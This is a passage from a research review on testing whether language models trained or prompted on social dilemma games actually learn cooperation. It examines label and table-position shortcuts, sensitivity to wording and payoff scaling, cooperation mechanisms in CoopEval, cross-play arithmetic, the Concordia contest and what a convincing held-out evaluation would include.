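Always cooperating reaches 90% of the highest total in chicken, 83% in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% in the stag hunt, 50% in Bach-or-Stravinsky and 13% in defective coordination, which matches the reported pattern. But in the stag hunt and Bach-or-Stravinsky, no strategy can do better against a random partner, so the extra regret there comes from the partner, not a failure of transfer. Defective coordination is the only one of the five games where always cooperating is the wrong choice for the total, and the models trained on the sum always cooperated in it.

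All five printed test prompts include a history in which the model played action4, its partner played action3, and they got 4 and 0 points. These payoffs are correct only for the prisoner's dilemma. The same moves give 3 and 0 in the stag hunt, and nothing to either player in defective coordination. The mismatch may exist only in the printed examples, but if it was also in the real prompts, the models received contradictory information about the payoffs.

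### A value or a label?

A model trained on the sum of payoffs might have learned to raise the total, or it might have learned to pick a particular label. The new labels don't settle the question, because they keep the numerical order of the old ones. The two explanations predict different answers only in some tests:

| Test prompt | A model that raises the total picks | A model that prefers the lower number picks | Models trained on the sum picked |
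|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, action3 means cooperation | action3 | action3 | action3 |
| Defective coordination, action3 labelled cooperation | action4 | action3 | action3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, action1 now means defection | action2 | action1 | mostly action1 |

For the test in the last row, Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the training labels. The models trained on their own payoff kept choosing action2, which had meant defection in training and now meant cooperation, so they looked very moral. The models trained on moral rewards looked worse for the same reason. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the meaning of the two labels and could not reverse it, but a simpler explanation is that they had learned which label to choose.

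The payoff table and the meanings of the labels never changed during training, so the models did not need to learn anything else. The researchers did vary the order in which the text around the table mentioned the labels, which at least prevented the models from simply choosing the label that came first in that text.

The table's layout also mattered, but only when both the rows and the columns were reversed. The researchers kept the labels' meanings the same throughout. Most models played much as before when only the rows or only the columns were reversed. When both were reversed, the models trained on their own payoff cooperated as often as they had previously defected, and looked more cooperative than the models trained on moral rewards. Reversing only the rows also moves cooperation to the bottom row but didn't cause this switch, so the models weren't just choosing the bottom row. They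 seem to have relied on some combination of the label and its position.

Three further versions of the dilemma changed the wording. The models' choices changed very little when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table and replaced "agent A" with "a friend". Their choices were closer to random in a story, without numbers, about two flatmates deciding who should clean, and in a prompt that named the prisoner's dilemma but left out the payoff table. Models trained on their own payoff still leaned towards defection, and those trained on the sum of both players' payoffs or the deontological penalty still leaned towards cooperation.

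Training also affected how the models answered prompts with no payoffs. When a prompt only mentioned a game and two actions, most models replied with one of the two action labels over 80% of the time. When the prompt also gave the partner's last move as action3, the models trained on their own payoff answered action4 more often than chance. Tennant and colleagues suggest that selfishness learned in one game may spread to other situations, though they acknowledge that label order could also explain this result.

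On balance, the tests suggest that the models learned to respond to labels and positions rather than to the total payoff. The deontological models did change their answer with the partner's last move, but a rule such as "answer the lower number with the lower number" would be enough to produce that. These are small models trained on one payoff table, so the results don't show what a larger model would learn, or what the same model would learn if the labels and payoffs changed from game to game.

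### Wording, scale and answer format

The way a prompt presents a game also affects models that were not trained on it. Cobben and colleagues wrote 1,535 single-round scenarios about AI risks, each with the structure of a simple game. In one prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. When two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus played the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, both cooperated in 98% of them. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs for "Action A" and "Action B", the figure fell to zero.

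Most of the other models changed in the same direction. Across 14 models, the share of prisoner's dilemmas in which both copies cooperated fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and pairs ended in mutual defection 91% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, even adding the numbers to the stories reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total by an average of 10.6 points, though a few models hardly changed.

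The same model can therefore look cooperative in one study and selfish in another. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet both cooperated in 75% of the prisoner's dilemma stories. But when *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told the same model to maximise its own points in four single-round dilemmas, it defected almost every time.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its equilibria unchanged, so any change in play is a response to how the numbers look. Han and colleagues tested for such changes in five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20. The models played 10,000 games of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The researchers also varied the language and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

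Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average over the five describes none of them well. The effect also depended on the prompt language, but the differences between languages are not purely linguistic, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties while asking the model to maximise a reward. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite.

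A model trained on an other-regarding reward should also play the same way when every payoff is multiplied by ten. The sum, the worse-off player's payoff, the product and inequity aversion all favour the same actions after that change. The combined reward used by Tennant and colleagues is an exception, because its penalty for betrayal stays at 3 points. In a game with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, defecting gains 10 points and incurs a 3-point penalty, so a model that had learned that formula should start defecting. A model that kept playing tit-for-tat would be following a habit instead. The researchers tried payoffs of up to 100 while choosing their training settings, but all the games in their transfer tests have payoffs between 0 and 4.

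How experimenters treat invalid answers can also change a score. Cobben and colleagues count answers their software can't read as failures in their main results, where Qwen3 30B reaches the highest total in 33% of scenarios. They leave those answers out of their cross-play analysis, where its self-play score is 43%. Han and colleagues ask again up to twice, then record a defection. Each of these rules is defensible, but reinforcement learning usually teaches a model to follow the answer format. If invalid answers count as defections, training can therefore raise the measured cooperation rate without making the model more cooperative.

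Option order also matters. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in a game where the players only have to make the same choice, the models' rate of matching fell by 10.5 points on average. Many had apparently been matching by choosing whichever option came first.

None of these studies trained the models on the games, and training might make a model more or less sensitive to wording. Gemma played similarly whether it saw its payoffs in a table or in sentences, but some effects of wording are as large as any a researcher would hope to get by changing the reward. A comparison made with one prompt can't show whether training changed how a model plays the game or only how it responds to that prompt.

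### When partners change

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of helping selfish players cooperate. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, in every combination of partners. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the higher price also pays the other $2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly.

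The four mechanisms work as follows:

- **Repetition:** the players stay together, with an 80% chance of another round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A longer version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated.
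- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay one another for particular actions.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table gives the average score, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

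| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When partners changed every round, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.32, even though players could see how each new partner had behaved. Giving players more information lowered it further. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, so selfish players had enough reason to cooperate. The size of the fall is uncertain because each combination of models ran only three times and both scores have margins of about 0.14.

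The models' written reasoning suggests why they did worse. With changing partners, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended or would do, and none mentioned reciprocity, which some models mentioned with a fixed partner. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. None of these models had trained on the games, but a model trained with one fixed partner could have the same difficulty, because it would have learned to read the history only as a record of how that partner treated it.

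The simulation changes only how common each model is, so the high scores after users switch models, though encouraging, don't mean that any model learned to cooperate. The earlier ten-round example works the same way. When the strategies start in equal numbers, tit-for-tat earns the most and becomes more common. Defectors then find fewer players to exploit and eventually disappear, and every remaining player earns 30 points.

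An individual score also doesn't show whether a player gained by making others worse off. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is above the payoff for mutual cooperation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Part of Gemini's gain came from other players' losses, so a developer who looked only at its score might mistake it for the better cooperator.

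### Mixed pairs and several welfare measures

Cobben and colleagues score the same self-play results in three ways, by whether the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, the highest payoff for the worse-off player, or the highest product of payoffs. The choice of measure hardly matters in their games, because the same outcome is best under all three in 90% of scenarios, and the exceptions are all in chicken. The average model pair reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma 47% of the time under every measure. In chicken, the figures were 77%, 77% and 74%.

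The measures sometimes differed more for individual models. Grok 4.1 Fast reached the highest total payoff in 54% of chicken scenarios but the best outcome for the worse-off player in only 40%, because when one player gives way, the total can match that of mutual caution even though the player who gave way gets less. The measures generally agree because the games chosen are symmetrical and mostly have a best outcome that treats both players equally. This agreement may not hold in settings such as Cleanup, where small learners with a high total divided the work and the apples very unequally.

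The researchers report cross-play, in which different models are paired, only for the total. These pairs reached the best outcome in 57% of scenarios, compared with 63% for pairs of identical models. Their rate was 13 percentage points lower than that of identical pairs in the prisoner's dilemma and 7 points lower in the stag hunt. It was 6 points higher in Bach-or-Stravinsky, because two copies of the same model often each choose the option that gives them the higher payoff.

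The most cooperative models lost the most. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 88% to 67%, while Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 35% to 39%. This looks like a failure to adapt to new partners, but it is mostly arithmetic. The prompts contain no information about which model the partner is, so Cobben and colleagues calculated the cross-play results by recombining answers from self-play. If a model cooperates in a share x of prisoner's dilemmas and its partners in a share y, and their choices are independent, both cooperate in a share

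$$x \cdot y \quad \text{instead of} \quad x^2$$

A model that cooperates more than its partners must therefore lose by this measure, and one that cooperates less must gain. The results show how often mixed pairs would fail with each model behaving as it does in self-play. The measure also gives zero both to a pair of defectors and to a cooperator whose partner exploits it.

The measured effect of contracts can depend heavily on the details of the experiment. Contracts were the most effective mechanism in *CoopEval*, but raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points in the study by Cobben and colleagues, who just told the model that the other party had signed a binding contract to cooperate. That gives a selfish player no new reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken it gives the player a reason not to. Models that were told the other side would swerve often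 drove straight on, and because both sides were told this, crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

### Unfamiliar scenarios and partners

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested agents on situations and partners that their designers had not seen. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The teams wrote the code that managed the model's memory and constructed its prompts, but they did not train the model itself.

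The agents talked and acted in five kinds of text-based scenario. In one, contestants on a reality show played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt, and could talk before choosing. The other four involved haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored the agents on 14 held-out ones.

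The organisers also varied how many copies of an agent were present. In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether they kept cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In "visitor" scenarios, a single copy had to adapt to the habits of an existing group. The two settings measure different abilities, since an agent that always cooperates could do well as a visitor among cooperators but badly as a resident once a defector arrived.

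The average agent scored 0.426, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were lower in scenarios where the organisers had judged in advance that an agent would need to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each requirement reduced the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

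Several teams said their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues warn that the agents may have overfitted to those scenarios, so their low held-out scores may not show the limits of what language models can do. The underlying model is also old and small. The gap between public and held-out scores is still relevant to reward training, which adapts a model to its training games far more directly than handwritten code does.

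### What a convincing test would include

Evaluating a model trained on an other-regarding reward requires held-out games in which different explanations of its behavior predict different moves. The game defective coordination works for a model trained on the summed reward, because the action that raises the total payoff is labelled as defection. It is less useful for a model trained on its own payoff, since selfishness and a preference for the training label "defect" predict the same choice. Swapping the labels separates the explanations for both models.

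New labels should have no natural order, which rules out A and B, and each should stand for cooperation half the time. The experimenter should also multiply the payoffs by a constant and reverse the table's rows and columns together, since that reversal was the only layout that exposed the problem in the Gemma models. The untrained model should receive all the same prompts for comparison.

The partners should include some that the model didn't meet in training. A partner that moves at random shows how the model responds to both cooperation and defection. A constant defector helps distinguish models trained on the summed reward, which favours cooperating with it in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, from those trained on the product or the worse-off player's payoff, which favour defecting. A partner trained on a different reward shows how models with different objectives play together, and one trained against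 the frozen model may expose weaknesses that no fixed program would.

Researchers also need several training runs. Playing more games with one trained model reduces the noise in that model's score, but it can't show whether another run would have produced a different strategy. Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark five times and found that scores typically varied by only 1.6 points. That figure covers the randomness in finished models' answers, but training adds further randomness. Tennant and colleagues used five runs per reward, but excluded those in which the model never produced a valid label.

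Five training runs may be too few to reveal a method's failures. About a quarter of Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment runs failed in some way. At that rate, a researcher would see no failures in three runs 42% of the time and none in five runs 24% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take at least eleven runs.
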